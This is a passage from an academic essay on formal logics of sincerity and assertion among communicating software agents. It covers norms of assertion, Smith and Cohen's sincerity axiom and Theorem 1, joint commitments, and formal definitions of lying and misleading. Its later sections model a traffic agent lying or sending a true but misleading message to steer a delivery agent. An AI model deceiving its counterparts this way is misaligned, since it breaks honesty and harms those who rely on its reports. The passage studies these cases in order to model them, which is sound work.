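p ∧ ¬KNOW x p

is true exactly when p ∧ ¬BEL x p is true. No agent in this logic can believe either of them about itself, since an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p. Moore's second sentence therefore gives no reason to prefer Williamson's rule to a rule about belief unless knowledge requires more than Cohen and Levesque ask for. The lottery does require more. A ticket holder who believes that the ticket will lose, and turns out to be right, knew it all along by their definition.

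Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, defends the truth rule. His best cases are predictions and conclusions about the past. A traffic agent that has watched the repair crew for years might say "the bridge will be open by nine". This seems proper to say even if the agent doesn't strictly know it, and if the bridge does open by nine, there is little to criticize. The truth rule alone does not explain what is wrong with flat assertions about lottery tickets, so Weiner appeals to general principles of cooperative conversation, which apply to every kind of speech act.

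The belief rule, which Kent Bach has defended, is the closest to ordinary ideas of sincerity. An assertion expresses a belief, so a speaker who lacks the belief misrepresents their own mind. *Epistemic norms of assertion and action* also cites Bach for the view that one ought to believe only what one knows. Someone who holds both views can say that a person who honestly reports a careless belief was wrong to form it but not to report it.

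In *Norms of Assertion*, Lackey (2007) argues that a speaker can assert something without knowing it and deserve no criticism. Her rule sets two conditions: it must be reasonable for the speaker to believe what they assert, and they must assert it at least partly because it is reasonable to believe. The rule is appealing because it judges speakers by how they respond to evidence, which they can do something about. The second condition excludes a traffic agent that sends "the bridge is open" every hour regardless of the sensor reading. Even when the agent's evidence supports the message, that evidence isn't why the agent sends it.

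The table applies these rules to a traffic agent that believes the bridge is open and says so. In the first case, a sensor with an excellent record has failed for the first time. In the second, the agent has relied on a source that it had good reason to distrust. The third case is the jammed sensor.

| Rule | Good sensor fails, bridge closed | Unreliable source, bridge closed | Jammed sensor, bridge open |
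|---|---|---|---|
| Assert only what you know | breaks it | breaks it | breaks it, unless true belief counts as knowledge |
| Assert only what is true | breaks it | breaks it | keeps it |
| Assert only what you believe | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Assert only what it is reasonable to believe | keeps it | breaks it | keeps it |
| Sincerity axiom | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |

A sincere but mistaken sender therefore always breaks the knowledge and truth rules, but it breaks Lackey's rule only if its evidence was poor. The axiom contains KNOW, but it has the same result here as the belief rule because KNOW occurs inside GOAL. Williamson's rule requires the sender to have knowledge, while the axiom only requires it to aim for the receiver to have knowledge, and an agent can have an aim it fails to achieve.

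*Reasonable Assertions* draws a similar distinction between the norm of a practice and its goal, and holds that philosophers who require assertions to be true tend to confuse the two. A goalkeeper aims to keep the ball out, but letting one in does not break the rules of football. On this view, truth is the goal of assertion, and a speaker who takes reasonable care but says something false has done nothing improper.

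Williamson and other defenders of the knowledge rule reply that such a speaker has broken the rule but has an excuse. People call it an excuse, they say, which suggests that there was something to excuse. Critics object that this introduces two senses of "proper", one for the assertion and one for the speaker. But both sides agree that the sender with the failed sensor is not to blame, and Smith and Cohen need only this point to describe mistaken messages as sent in good faith.

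### The teacher who does not believe her lesson

The main case behind Lackey's rule also raises a difficulty for the sincerity axiom. Stella, a fourth-grade teacher, is a devout Christian who has believed in creationism since early childhood and thinks evolutionary theory is false. She admits that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and that her view rests on faith. She also thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports, so she tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion because Stella sets her own belief aside.

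Lackey first used such cases in 1999 to challenge the principle that a hearer can gain knowledge from a speaker's word only if the speaker has that knowledge (Milić, 2016, *Against selfless assertions*). Stella does not believe what she teaches, so on the usual view she does not know it, yet her pupils seem to come to know it. Their belief is true, which is enough for knowledge under Cohen and Levesque's definition. It also comes from a lesson that follows the evidence, so it may satisfy a stricter definition too.

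The truth rule and Lackey's rule permit Stella's statement. The belief rule forbids it, and if knowledge requires belief, so does the knowledge rule.

Stella teaches her pupils that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but she believes this is false. If she wants them to believe it, the axiom counts her as insincere, because a sincere agent cannot aim for others to believe what it thinks is false. A traffic agent that sends a van to a closed bridge because of a faulty sensor is still sincere. A receiver would do better to listen to Stella, because what she teaches is true.

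Telling the pupils her own view would not make Stella sincere in this sense. Suppose she says "Humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, but I don't believe it". This is one of Moore's sentences, and Lackey has to explain why it sounds absurd if each half is proper. Lackey's explanation adds a second rule, which forbids misleading one's audience. Milić replies that being misleading is not the only thing that makes such sentences absurd. But the pupils could believe the whole sentence without contradiction, since its second half is about Stella's beliefs and not their own. They would then be right about what she thinks. The axiom would still count her aim as insincere, because she would still want them to believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she regards as false.

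Philosophers have proposed several ways to reconcile Stella with the knowledge rule, and some of these help the axiom more than others.

One approach is to deny that Stella is making an ordinary assertion of her own. John Turri suggests that she speaks for the community of science educators, which does know that humans evolved. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, compares this to advertising. When a copywriter writes that a toothpaste will freshen your breath, the company is making the assertion, not the writer. Tebben objects that other selfless speakers clearly speak for themselves. For example, Bruno looks at his loving family and stable job and assures his wife that he has a happy future, although his depression prevents him from believing it. Milić proposes two accounts and stays neutral between them, but develops one in more detail. On that account, Stella is presenting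 the material, which involves a different commitment and intention from asserting it.

This approach may help with the knowledge rule, but it does little for the axiom, which covers every action by which one agent means to affect another's beliefs. If Stella wants her pupils to believe in evolution, the axiom applies whether she asserts it, presents it or reads it out on the school's behalf.

A more promising suggestion is that she instead wants them to believe that the evidence best supports evolution. She believes this herself, so she can sincerely want them to believe it. But nine-year-olds usually believe what their teacher tells them, and Stella presumably knows this. If she expects them to conclude that evolution is true, then by realism they do so in every world she has chosen, which makes their believing it one of her goals in this theory. The suggestion works only if she expects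 the pupils to distinguish what the evidence supports from what is true, as an older class might.

Stella may believe the lesson after all. Turri ran two sets of experiments with stories like hers. The first set left out the statement that the speaker did not believe what they said, and participants mostly thought that the speaker believed and knew it, and that the assertion was proper. The second set included the statement, and participants still mostly thought the speaker believed what they said. Tebben replies that these participants were rejecting part of the story. A teacher who does not believe her own lesson may be rare, but Lackey can stipulate that Stella is one, and the results do not show that such a teacher is impossible.

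Martin Montminy accepts that Stella lacks the belief and argues that she breaks the knowledge rule for a good reason. He compares her to someone in an example of Williamson's who shouts "that is your train" without knowing that it is, because the other person might otherwise miss it. Milić objects that Lackey had already set the train case aside as a different kind of problem, and that Stella's assertion seems proper in itself, not merely excusable. Still, Montminy's reply fits the 1985 definition of sincerity well, because that definition allows an agent to lack sincerity, so one can say that Stella is insincere about evolution and right to be. The reply does not fit the 1996 theory, where every agent is sincere and no agent like Stella can exist.

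Tebben's own solution is to argue that knowledge requires commitment to a proposition's truth but not belief in it. Stella is committed to the truth of what she teaches, so on this view she knows it and obeys the knowledge rule. Pascal Engel has made the related suggestion that selfless speakers accept what they say, meaning that they are willing to use it as a premise in their reasoning. Tebben doubts that this rescues the knowledge rule, because he doubts that knowledge requires acceptance.

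Changing KNOW alone would not make Stella sincere, because her pupils can know only what is true, and evolution would still be false in every world compatible with her beliefs. A designer would have to change BEL to represent what Stella accepts in the classroom. She would then be sincere, because evolution would be true in every world she aimed for.

A traffic agent can present the same choice. Suppose the city requires it to report what an official register lists, and the register lists the bridge as open. The agent also estimates from sensors that the bridge is closed, and it routes its own repair trucks by that estimate. If BEL stands for the estimate, the agent is in Stella's position when it tells the delivery agent that the bridge is open. If BEL stands for the register, its message is sincere. But if designers always let BEL stand for whatever record an agent bases its messages on,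 no agent could ever say something it did not believe. For insincerity to be possible, they have to identify an agent's beliefs by something other than its messages, such as where it sends its own trucks.

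## What a receiver can infer from a message

A delivery agent usually cannot see where a traffic agent sends its own repair trucks. It has only the message, and from that it must decide whether to send the van. Smith and Cohen proved a result about this situation, which they call Theorem 1. If the two agents mutually know that the traffic agent has asserted that the bridge is open, then the traffic agent believed, just before sending the message, that the bridge was open. (Two agents mutually know something when it is true and they mutually believe it.)

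### Attempts and assertions

Smith and Cohen define every type of message as an attempt, because a sender does not control how a receiver reacts. If I ask you to close the door, I may be sure that you understood me, but you may still leave it open. An attempt therefore has a goal, which the sender would like to reach, and a minimum, which the sender commits itself to reaching. When x does e, this is an attempt with goal q and minimum r if three things hold just before e:

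- x believes that q is not yet true.
- x has the goal of doing e so that q is then true.
- x intends to do e so that at least r is then true.

Whether a speaker can drop a failed request depends on whether the goal or the minimum failed. In *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998), if someone asks for a door to be opened and the other person refuses, only the goal has failed and the speaker can drop the matter. If the speaker thinks the other person did not hear, the minimum has failed and the speaker has to ask again.

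To define an assertion, let b stand for "x believed p just before e". When the traffic agent asserts that the bridge is open, its goal is that the delivery agent believe b. Its minimum is that the delivery agent take it as common ground that the traffic agent had this goal. (The printed definition has the two agents in the opposite order in this clause, which would make it the sender's view of the common ground, but the proof and the accompanying explanation use the receiver's.)

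Neither the goal nor the minimum requires the delivery agent to believe that the bridge is open. The traffic agent achieves everything it attempted if the delivery agent thinks, "It believes the bridge is open, but it's wrong."

In Cohen and Levesque's 1990 definition of assertion, the speaker makes it public that they want the hearer to *know* that the speaker believes p. The 1996 definition uses "believe" instead of "know", so the proof of Theorem 1 needs the sincerity axiom to get from believing to knowing.

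### From an assertion to a belief

The proof concerns the moment just before the traffic agent (x) sends its message (e) to the delivery agent (y).

1. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y b)?). The traffic agent has the goal that the delivery agent believe b after the message. This is part of the definition of an assertion.
2. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y b)?). By the sincerity axiom, it also has the goal that the delivery agent know b.
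3. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;b?). An agent can know only what is true, so b is true after the message in every world the traffic agent has chosen.
4. GOAL x (BEL x p). Although b is true after the message, it describes the moment before it, which is the present moment. In every chosen world, then, the traffic agent now believes that the bridge is open.
5. BEL x p. The traffic agent really does believe that the bridge is open.

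Smith and Cohen infer step 5 from step 4 with the words "which entails". This inference needs an argument, since having a goal does not normally make it come true. For example, a traffic agent may have the goal that a bridge be open while the bridge is closed.

Suppose, then, that step 4 holds but the traffic agent does not believe p. By introspection, it believes that it does not believe p:

BEL x (¬BEL x p)

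By realism, whatever it believes is true in all its chosen worlds:

GOAL x (¬BEL x p)

But by step 4, the traffic agent believes p in all those worlds. This is impossible because its goals are consistent, so the agent must believe p.

Smith and Cohen build on the theory in *On Acting Together*, where Levesque, Cohen and Nunes assume that agents have perfect introspection and that their goals are consistent with each other and with their beliefs. These assumptions are enough for this argument, even without full realism, because a goal of believing p conflicts with the belief that one does not believe p.

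The argument works for beliefs because an agent cannot choose among states of its own mind. The traffic agent chooses from the worlds compatible with what it believes, and it has the same beliefs in all of them. It can leave out the worlds where the bridge is closed, but it cannot choose a world where it believes something different about the bridge.

The same argument fails for the bridge itself because it would require that if the bridge is closed, the traffic agent believes it is closed, which the theory doesn't guarantee. Sincerity therefore guarantees more about the sender's beliefs than about the world. An assertion also rules out the possibility that the sender has no opinion, because in this logic even an agent that is undecided about the bridge is never undecided about whether it believes the bridge is open.

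Timing matters in step 4 because a goal to believe something later implies nothing about what an agent believes now. For example, a traffic agent that has just ordered an inspection may aim to believe by noon that the bridge is open, without believing it yet. The proof avoids this problem because b refers to the moment before the message.

Theorem 1 also depends on introspection. It is false of the traffic agent described earlier, which answers questions about itself from an hourly copy of its table. That agent can sincerely assert that a bridge is open when the table it plans with lists the bridge as closed.

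### The other conditions

Smith and Cohen's summary of the theorem adds the conditions that the network works, the channel is reliable and the message does not make its own content false. The last condition is needed only to conclude that the sender still believes p afterwards.

What the agents know about each other depends on whether the message arrives and whether the sender can tell that it did. The five steps above require only that the assertion took place, so they hold even if the message is lost, but then the delivery agent learns nothing. If the message arrives and the traffic agent can't tell, the delivery agent can still infer what the traffic agent believed, which may be all it needs to route the van. However, the traffic agent can't count on the delivery agent having made that inference.

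Acknowledgements do not fully remove doubt about whether messages arrive. The delivery agent can confirm receipt, and the traffic agent can confirm the confirmation, but whoever sends the last message does not learn from the exchange whether it arrived. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that the channel is reliable and that each agent believes it is. In their scheme for passing on information, the receiver may acknowledge a message or stay silent, and either way the sender has no unfinished commitment.

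They also say that the receiver need not be convinced. It may have information that the sender lacks, and so doubt or reject p while accepting that the sender believes it. To adopt the belief, the receiver needs a further reason to rely on the sender's judgement, such as the 1985 property of treating the sender as an expert on p.

### How sincerity becomes mutual trust

Theorem 1 is a fact about the traffic agent. The delivery agent can use the theorem only if it believes the traffic agent is sincere, which it does because the sincerity axiom holds in every world the theory allows.

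Cohen and Levesque had stated the general principle in 1985: if something is a theorem, every agent believes that it is always true.

The principle also applies to its own results. Because it is now a theorem that the delivery agent believes every agent is sincere, the traffic agent believes that the delivery agent believes this.

The process can continue forever, so sincerity is a matter of mutual belief, as is anything that follows from it, including the statement that whoever asserts p believed p. Therefore, if the two agents mutually know that the traffic agent asserted p, they mutually know that it believed p. Smith and Cohen draw this stronger conclusion in the last line of their proof, although their printed theorem mentions only the sender's belief.

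The agents therefore trust one another in the same way that they believe "if the bridge is open, it is open".

In the 1985 treatment of requests, the hearer's belief in the speaker's sincerity was one of three separate conditions. The hearer must take it as common ground that

- the speaker is sincere about wanting the hearer to commit to the action,
- the hearer is competent to perform its own actions, and
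- the action is not permanently impossible.

The conditions about competence and possibility are theorems, so nobody has to check them. The 1996 axiom puts sincerity on the same footing.

In the 1998 paper, Smith and colleagues assume separately that agents are sincere and that each believes the other is sincere. The second assumption is redundant if sincerity is an axiom. If sincerity is only a fact about these particular agents, the second assumption is necessary but still doesn't establish everything that Theorem 1 does. The delivery agent could infer what the traffic agent believes, but the traffic agent might not realise that the delivery agent trusted it. Full mutual trust would require an assumption at every level of nested belief.

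### Trust as a default

A receiver can also trust a sender until it has a reason not to. For example, Cohen and Levesque adopted a default rule in 1990 that lets an observer conclude that the speaker of a declarative sentence believes it.

The rule applies separately at each level of belief about belief, so it can represent partial suspicion. Suppose the delivery agent thinks the traffic agent is lying about the bridge but considers itself a convincing liar. The delivery agent then concludes that the traffic agent thinks it has deceived the delivery agent, but not that the traffic agent believes the bridge is open. Under the 1996 axiom, the delivery agent could not think that the traffic agent was lying or that it considered itself a convincing liar.

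The 1990 default rule also connects a sentence directly to the speaker's state of mind, which Theorem 1 does not do. The theorem starts from mutual knowledge that an assertion has occurred. But whether a message is an assertion depends partly on what the sender wants, and the delivery agent receives only text, which an engineer testing the network could also have sent.

Raymond Perrault, who had written the 1979 paper on speech acts with Cohen, used defaults more thoroughly. In Perrault (1987), in *Towards a Semantic Theory of Discourse*, he explains that utterances convey attitudes by convention, but that the speaker need not have the attitude conveyed, as with irony and lies. His theory appears in *An Application Of Default Logic To Speech Act Theory*. Its two central rules are, in the notation used here,

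x says p ⇒ BEL x p

BEL y (BEL x p) ⇒ BEL y p

The arrow ⇒ means "conclude this unless it contradicts something already established". Agents also apply the rules when reasoning about one another. When the delivery agent receives "the bridge is open", it concludes by the first rule that the traffic agent believes this, and by the second that the bridge is open. The second conclusion goes beyond Theorem 1, which covers only the traffic agent's belief. If the delivery agent already believes that the bridge is closed, and keeps that belief, the second rule does not apply.

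Appelt and Konolige (1988), in *A Practical Nonmonotonic Theory for Reasoning about Speech Acts*, credit this theory with handling an undetected lie correctly. The hearer ends up with the same beliefs as if the speaker had told the truth, and the speaker does not come to believe the lie. But they found that the theory handles a speaker with no opinion less well. Suppose the traffic agent has no idea whether the bridge is open and announces that it is. It expects the delivery agent to believe the announcement, so it now believes that the delivery agent believes the bridge is open. By the second rule, the traffic agent then comes to believe that the bridge is open, only because it made the announcement. It remembers having had no opinion a moment ago, but that does not contradict having one now.

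Their remedy is to rank the evidence. What an agent knows about itself and the other agent goes in a lower layer, which overrides the defaults in the layer above. Speakers and hearers then follow different rules. Uttering a sentence should leave the speaker's own opinion of it unchanged. A hearer accepts the sentence unless the lower layer contains evidence of one of three things:

- The sentence is false.
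- The speaker does not believe it.
- The speaker was not trying to make the hearer believe it, as when someone tests a microphone.

Appelt and Konolige built the theory into a program that plans utterances. They also objected that Cohen and Levesque's approach without defaults would be hard to implement, because some of its conditions concern what an agent does *not* believe. A program would have to keep an explicit record of what it does not believe, which is difficult or impossible.

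For a delivery agent that deals with strangers, a default assumption of sincerity seems more sensible than an axiom. The agent can conclude from a message that the traffic agent believes a bridge is open, then withdraw that conclusion if it later finds that the traffic agent's own records listed the bridge as closed. Under the axiom, it cannot conclude that the traffic agent was insincere, so it must decide that the message was not an assertion or that it has misunderstood the records. The advantage of the axiom is that a designer can prove once that certain messages create certain commitments, without checking each time whether evidence blocks a default.

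### Requests

A receiver reasons from a request much as it does from an assertion. If a sincere traffic agent tells a delivery agent to "take the north road", it wants the delivery agent to commit to taking that road. In Cohen and Levesque's 1985 account, an agent that commits to one of its own actions will eventually perform it, unless it decides that it never can. The delivery agent therefore concludes that the traffic agent wants it to take the north road at some point.

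Assuming sincerity, the delivery agent can infer from the request only what the traffic agent wants. It takes the north road only if it is helpful, meaning willing to adopt that goal. Helpfulness plays the same role for requests as expertise does for assertions.

The first inference fails for "Go jump in the lake" when both parties know that the lake is freezing, because the sincerity condition does not hold. Cohen and Levesque reach the same result when there is no lake. Agents do not adopt goals they believe impossible, so the hearer will not commit to jumping in. The speaker knows this, so cannot have the goal that the hearer commit to it.

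Under the 1996 axiom, a speaker cannot be insincere. Smith and Cohen's Proposition 3 states that anyone who has made a request has the commitment that goes with it, so someone who lacks that commitment has not made a request, whatever words they used. Likewise, by Theorem 1, a traffic agent that does not believe the bridge is open has not asserted that it is open. On Searle's account, by contrast, an insincere assertion is still an assertion. Under the axiom, every doubt about a sender's honesty therefore becomes a doubt about what kind of message it sent, which the delivery agent may find no easier to resolve.

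### Joint commitments

The commitment behind a request matters because Smith and Cohen want messages to create teams. Levesque and his co-authors use the example of a convoy to explain what a team needs. Driver A leads the way until driver B knows the route home. Each intends to do their part and knows that the other does too. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost, and make other plans. The convoy can break up even though neither driver has done anything inconsiderate.

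To hold together, each member has to do more than pursue the goal. A member that privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must take on a new goal, which is to make this mutually believed. Levesque and colleagues call an agent's state a weak goal if it is either pursuing the original goal or trying to tell its partner why it has stopped. In a joint commitment, the agents mutually believe that

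- the task is not yet done,
- both of them want it done, and
- each will keep at least a weak goal towards it until they mutually believe that it is done, impossible or no longer relevant.

Suppose the delivery agent asks the traffic agent to keep the bridge's barrier raised until the van has crossed. By Proposition 3, the delivery agent has already committed itself to this being done, and to telling the traffic agent if, for example, the van breaks down. The traffic agent has no obligation yet. If it confirms, it in effect asserts that it has taken on the task, and by a parallel result, Proposition 4, it has. By Smith and Cohen's Theorem 3, a request followed by a confirmation creates a joint commitment, provided the agents mutually know that both messages occurred. If the barrier's motor then jams, the traffic agent must tell the delivery agent.

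An offer creates a much weaker commitment. Smith and colleagues describe a bystander who sees someone loaded with packages, says "Let me help you" and reaches for the door. The bystander intends to open it only while they think the other person wants it open. The bystander may drop the plan without saying so, and the other person need not say if they change their mind. Such a weak commitment is enough for a few seconds at a door, but not when a van has to wait an hour at a barrier.

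The proof of Proposition 3 is only a sketch, and it needs an assumption that the proof of Theorem 1 does not. Sincerity implies that the requester has the goal of having the commitment, but the proof must also show that the requester has the commitment. For beliefs, the corresponding step follows from introspection, because an agent is right about what it believes now. But a commitment also requires that the agent will not drop its goal later without one of the permitted reasons. A delivery agent may honestly expect to keep its commitment and then abandon it an hour later. Introspection about its present beliefs and goals does not rule this out, so the proof must also assume that agents are right about their own persistence.

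Smith and Cohen acknowledge a related difficulty in a footnote. If an agent changes its mind, one would like to say that it has violated the joint commitment, but in their model the commitment never existed. The traffic agent could keep the barrier raised for forty minutes, relying on a joint commitment that, according to the theory, did not exist.

Suspicion has a similar effect. Levesque and colleagues observe that two parties have no joint commitment if either suspects the other, or even believes that the other thinks it is suspicious, because the required mutual belief is missing. They give this as the reason international treaties usually depend on verification, and say their account offers no criteria for avoiding deception. Six years later, the sincerity axiom removed one source of suspicion by assumption, at every level of nested belief.

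### Without the axiom

The table compares what each message establishes with and without the sincerity axiom, granting that agents are right about their own persistence.

| Message | With the axiom | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion of p | The sender believed p. | The sender wanted the receiver to believe that it believed p. |
| Request | The requester has the commitment it presents itself as having. | The requester was trying to appear committed. |
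| Confirmation | The confirmer has taken on the task. | The confirmer was trying to appear to have taken it on. |
| Request, then confirmation | The agents have a joint commitment. | Each was trying to appear committed, and neither need be. |
| Refusal | The refuser believes that it will never take on the task. | The refuser wanted the requester to believe that it thought so. |

Ending a joint task also depends on sincerity. In Smith and Cohen's account, both agents' obligations end after the traffic agent asserts that it has done what the delivery agent asked and the delivery agent asserts that it believes this. The two assertions create the necessary mutual belief only if each agent believes what it asserts.

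The entries in the right-hand column follow from the definitions alone, so even a receiver that does not trust the sender at all can rely on them once it knows the message's type. A delivery agent that learns only what the traffic agent wants it to believe can still consider what the traffic agent would gain from that belief.

A designer can also restore the stronger conclusions for particular senders by treating sincerity as a property, as in 1985. The relevant proposition for Theorem 1 is b, about the sender's own belief, rather than p, about the bridge. The delivery agent therefore only needs to assume that the traffic agent is sincere about its own beliefs.

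## Lies, half-truths, side effects and silence

When some senders are insincere, a designer needs a way to describe what they do. The most familiar example is lying. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque defined a lie as an assertion of p by a speaker who believes that p is false. By this definition, a traffic agent whose records list the bridge as closed lies if it asserts that the bridge is open, even if the records are out of date and the bridge has reopened.

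### Why nobody can lie by announcing it

Cohen and Levesque needed the definition for a puzzle about performatives. You can make a request by saying "I request you to open the door", but you can't lie by saying "I lie to you that the door is open".

Suppose the traffic agent sends the message "I lie to you that the bridge is open". The message is true only if, by sending it, the traffic agent lies and therefore asserts that the bridge is open. To assert this, the traffic agent must intend the delivery agent to take it as common ground that the traffic agent wants to be known to believe that the bridge is open.

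The message can't have that effect. If the delivery agent takes it at face value, it concludes that the traffic agent believes it is lying and so believes the bridge is closed. If the delivery agent doesn't take it at face value, that is because it already thinks the traffic agent has no wish to be believed. In both cases, it won't attribute the required goal to the traffic agent. A sender that understands this cannot intend the effect, so it has made no assertion and told no lie.

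The same reasoning applies to hinting and insinuating, which fail when the speaker announces them. Announcing a request, by contrast, helps it succeed, because a request is an attempt to make one's state of mind public.

### Lying under the sincerity axiom

The 1990 theory allows an ordinary, unannounced lie because the liar does not have to want anyone to *know* anything. The liar chooses worlds in which the hearer takes it as common ground that the liar believes p, and what a hearer takes as common ground can be false. The word "know" appears only in the goal the liar wants to appear to have.

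No lie can occur in Smith and Cohen's 1996 theory. By Theorem 1, anyone who asserts p believed p just before doing so. A liar would also have believed ¬p at that moment, which is impossible because an agent's beliefs are consistent. The definition of a lie still makes sense, but no event that the theory allows satisfies it. Modeling deception therefore requires dropping or weakening the sincerity axiom.

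Weakening the sincerity axiom only for statements about whether a bridge is open would not allow any lies, because Theorem 1 needs only sincerity about the sender's own beliefs. To allow lies, the exemption has to cover statements about those beliefs too.

Some liars are insincere only about what they believe. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, borrow an example from the philosopher James Mahon. A crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that the organisation has no informants. The agent knows this is false, but the boss wants him to think that the boss believes it.

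### True statements that mislead

A sender can also deceive without asserting anything it disbelieves. Suppose inspectors close a cracked bridge to traffic but leave the barrier raised so that their own trucks can get through. The traffic agent knows this, and it knows that the delivery agent takes a raised barrier to mean an open bridge. It wants the delivery van off the other roads, so it sends the message "the barrier is raised".

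Let q stand for "the barrier is raised" and p, as before, for "the bridge is open". The traffic agent believes q, so its message satisfies the rule "assert only what you believe". The message also doesn't violate the axiom, since no agent can violate it with respect to something it believes.

But the traffic agent also has a goal concerning p:

GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?)

The traffic agent believes the bridge will still be closed after the message, and a sincere agent cannot aim to produce a belief it expects to be false. The axiom therefore rules out the plan.

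Theorem 1 alone would not protect the delivery agent here. It lets the delivery agent conclude that the traffic agent believes the barrier is raised, which is true but doesn't help. The axiom also lets it conclude that the sender was not trying to induce any belief the sender thought false, including beliefs the message doesn't mention.

### Foreseeing another agent's mistake

The axiom applies so broadly that it has an awkward consequence. Suppose the delivery agent believes, because of an old map, that the bridge is open. The traffic agent knows that the bridge is closed and that the delivery agent is mistaken. It is about to switch on the street lights, and it believes that once they are on, the bridge will still be closed and the delivery agent will still think it is open.

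Let e be the event of switching on the lights. The following derivation uses only Smith and Cohen's formula and Cohen and Levesque's published assumptions about belief and goals, but it does not appear in Smith and Cohen's paper.

1. BEL x (HAPPENS x e;(¬p ∧ BEL y p)?). The traffic agent foresees that after its next act, the delivery agent will hold a false belief.
2. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(¬p ∧ BEL y p)?). By realism, this happens in every world the traffic agent has chosen.
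3. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?). This is part of what step 2 states.
4. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y p)?). This follows by the sincerity axiom.
5. GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;p?). Only truths can be known.

By step 2, the bridge is closed after e in every chosen world, but by step 5 it is open. Goals are consistent, so step 1 must be false. Read literally, the axiom prevents an agent from ever foreseeing that another agent will be mistaken after its own next act.

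Steps 1 to 5 also apply to acts other than messages and to mistakes that the traffic agent did not cause. They apply even when the traffic agent is trying to correct the mistake, for example if it is about to send "the bridge is closed" but is sure that the delivery agent will trust the map instead.

This affects Smith and Cohen's own analysis of a diagram of conversation by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, in which one party reports that a task is done and the other replies that it isn't. In the theory, the second party can make this reply only if it thinks the first might accept it, so a party that is certain of being ignored cannot object.

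The problem arises only when one agent is certain that another is mistaken. If the traffic agent thinks the delivery agent might have looked at a newer map, then some world compatible with its beliefs contains no mistake, and it can limit its choice to such worlds. An agent that is almost sure of another's error can therefore remain sincere by aiming for the unlikely case in which there is no error.

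The 1985 version has a milder form of the problem. Sincerity was then a property, so the derivation would show only that the traffic agent was insincere about p, not that it couldn't exist. The weaker link between beliefs and goals would also limit the result to mistakes that the traffic agent considered inevitable. But Cohen and Levesque had already accepted that goals spread to side effects. They proved that if an agent has the goal p and believes that, whatever happens, q holds whenever p does, then it also has the goal q. They thought this plausible because their operator covers whatever follows from an agent's goals, and because in such a case nobody could achieve p without q.

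The same result would be much harder to accept for intentions, and logicians have worked on avoiding it. Cohen and Levesque say their 1990 theory of intention lets an agent intend something without having to intend all its foreseen side effects. *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) offers a different semantics to deal with many of these problems. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* relates beliefs, goals and intentions in a way that avoids commitment to unwanted side effects. It also separates an agent's choice of actions from the outcomes that the environment determines, a distinction that the hopeful sender with the failed sensor ignored. But the sincerity axiom is about goals, so a remedy that applies only to intentions does not change it.

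### Replacing goals with intentions

The natural repair is to restrict the axiom to beliefs that the sender *intends* to produce. The right-hand side should keep GOAL. In logics where an agent intends whatever follows logically from what it intends, intending someone to know that the bridge is open implies intending the bridge to be open. An honest traffic agent has no such intention, since it merely believes that the bridge is open. With INT for intention, the repaired axiom is

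INT x (HAPPENS x e;(BEL y p)?) → GOAL x (HAPPENS x e;(KNOW y p)?)

The traffic agent that switches on the lights no longer causes a contradiction, because it doesn't intend the delivery agent's mistake. The misleading message about the barrier is still excluded, because its sender intended to cause a mistake.

Whether the repair also excludes lies depends on what intention means. Cohen and Levesque define it as a kind of persistent goal. An agent with a persistent goal believes that something is not yet true and chooses to have it become true later. It doesn't give up the goal until it believes that it has succeeded, that success is impossible, or that its reason for trying no longer holds. This definition correctly treats side effects as unintended. The traffic agent thinks the delivery agent's mistake already exists, so it can't have a persistent goal of producing it. If the lights were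 about to cause a new mistake and then failed to, the traffic agent would not try again, so it would have no persistent goal in that case either.

The same definition makes lies possible again. When a sender asserts p, its chosen goal is to be thought to believe p, but it intends only that the receiver take it as common ground that the sender *had* this goal. A liar does have this goal, so the belief it intends to produce is true. Lying therefore doesn't violate the repaired axiom, and the proof of Theorem 1 fails at its second step.

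If a designer made the goal of an assertion an intention of this persistent kind, the sender would be committed to trying again until the receiver believed the sender was honest. The two-part definition of an attempt is meant to avoid that commitment.

A weaker notion of intention works better. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, INT x p means that x intends p in what it is doing now. An agent's intentions are consistent, and it is right about its own intentions, but it can believe something without intending it and need not keep trying to achieve what it intends. If this operator replaces GOAL in the goal part of an assertion, Theorem 1 holds again. The sender intends the receiver to believe that the sender believes p, so by the repaired axiom the sender believes p in all its chosen worlds. By introspection and realism, it then believes p.

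The repair has a drawback. Suppose the traffic agent truthfully reports that the north bridge is closed, and foresees that the delivery agent will wrongly conclude that the east bridge is open. The traffic agent doesn't want this to happen, but it has other work to do and adds nothing to the message. The original axiom forbids this, but the repaired one permits it. The van arrives at a closed bridge whether or not the sender meant to mislead, and the delivery agent cannot tell which was the case.

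The repair also helps with the case of Stella, the teacher who does not believe in evolution. If she wants her pupils to believe only that the evidence supports evolution, the repair allows her to foresee that they will conclude evolution is true without intending them to.

### Kinds of dishonesty

Sakama and colleagues wanted to compare lying with other kinds of dishonesty, so they gave each a formula. COM x y p means that x communicates p to y. In the notation used here, x lies to y about p when

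COM x y p ∧ BEL x ¬p ∧ INT x (BEL y p)

For cases like the crime boss, they change the last part to INT x (BEL y (BEL x p)), so that the liar, x, only wants y to think that x believes p.

Bullshit, a term they take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, is communication by someone who has no belief either way:

COM x y p ∧ ¬BEL x p ∧ ¬BEL x ¬p

Their example of bullshit is a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who advises clients to buy stocks without knowing whether this is the best strategy. The consultant doesn't care whether the clients agree. A salesperson on commission who praises a product without knowing anything about it does want the customer to agree. This is *intentional* bullshit, which adds the condition INT x (BEL y p), meaning that speaker x intends hearer y to believe p. Agents in this logic can't bullshit about their own beliefs, because introspection leaves them with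 no uncertainty about what they believe.

Someone withholds p when

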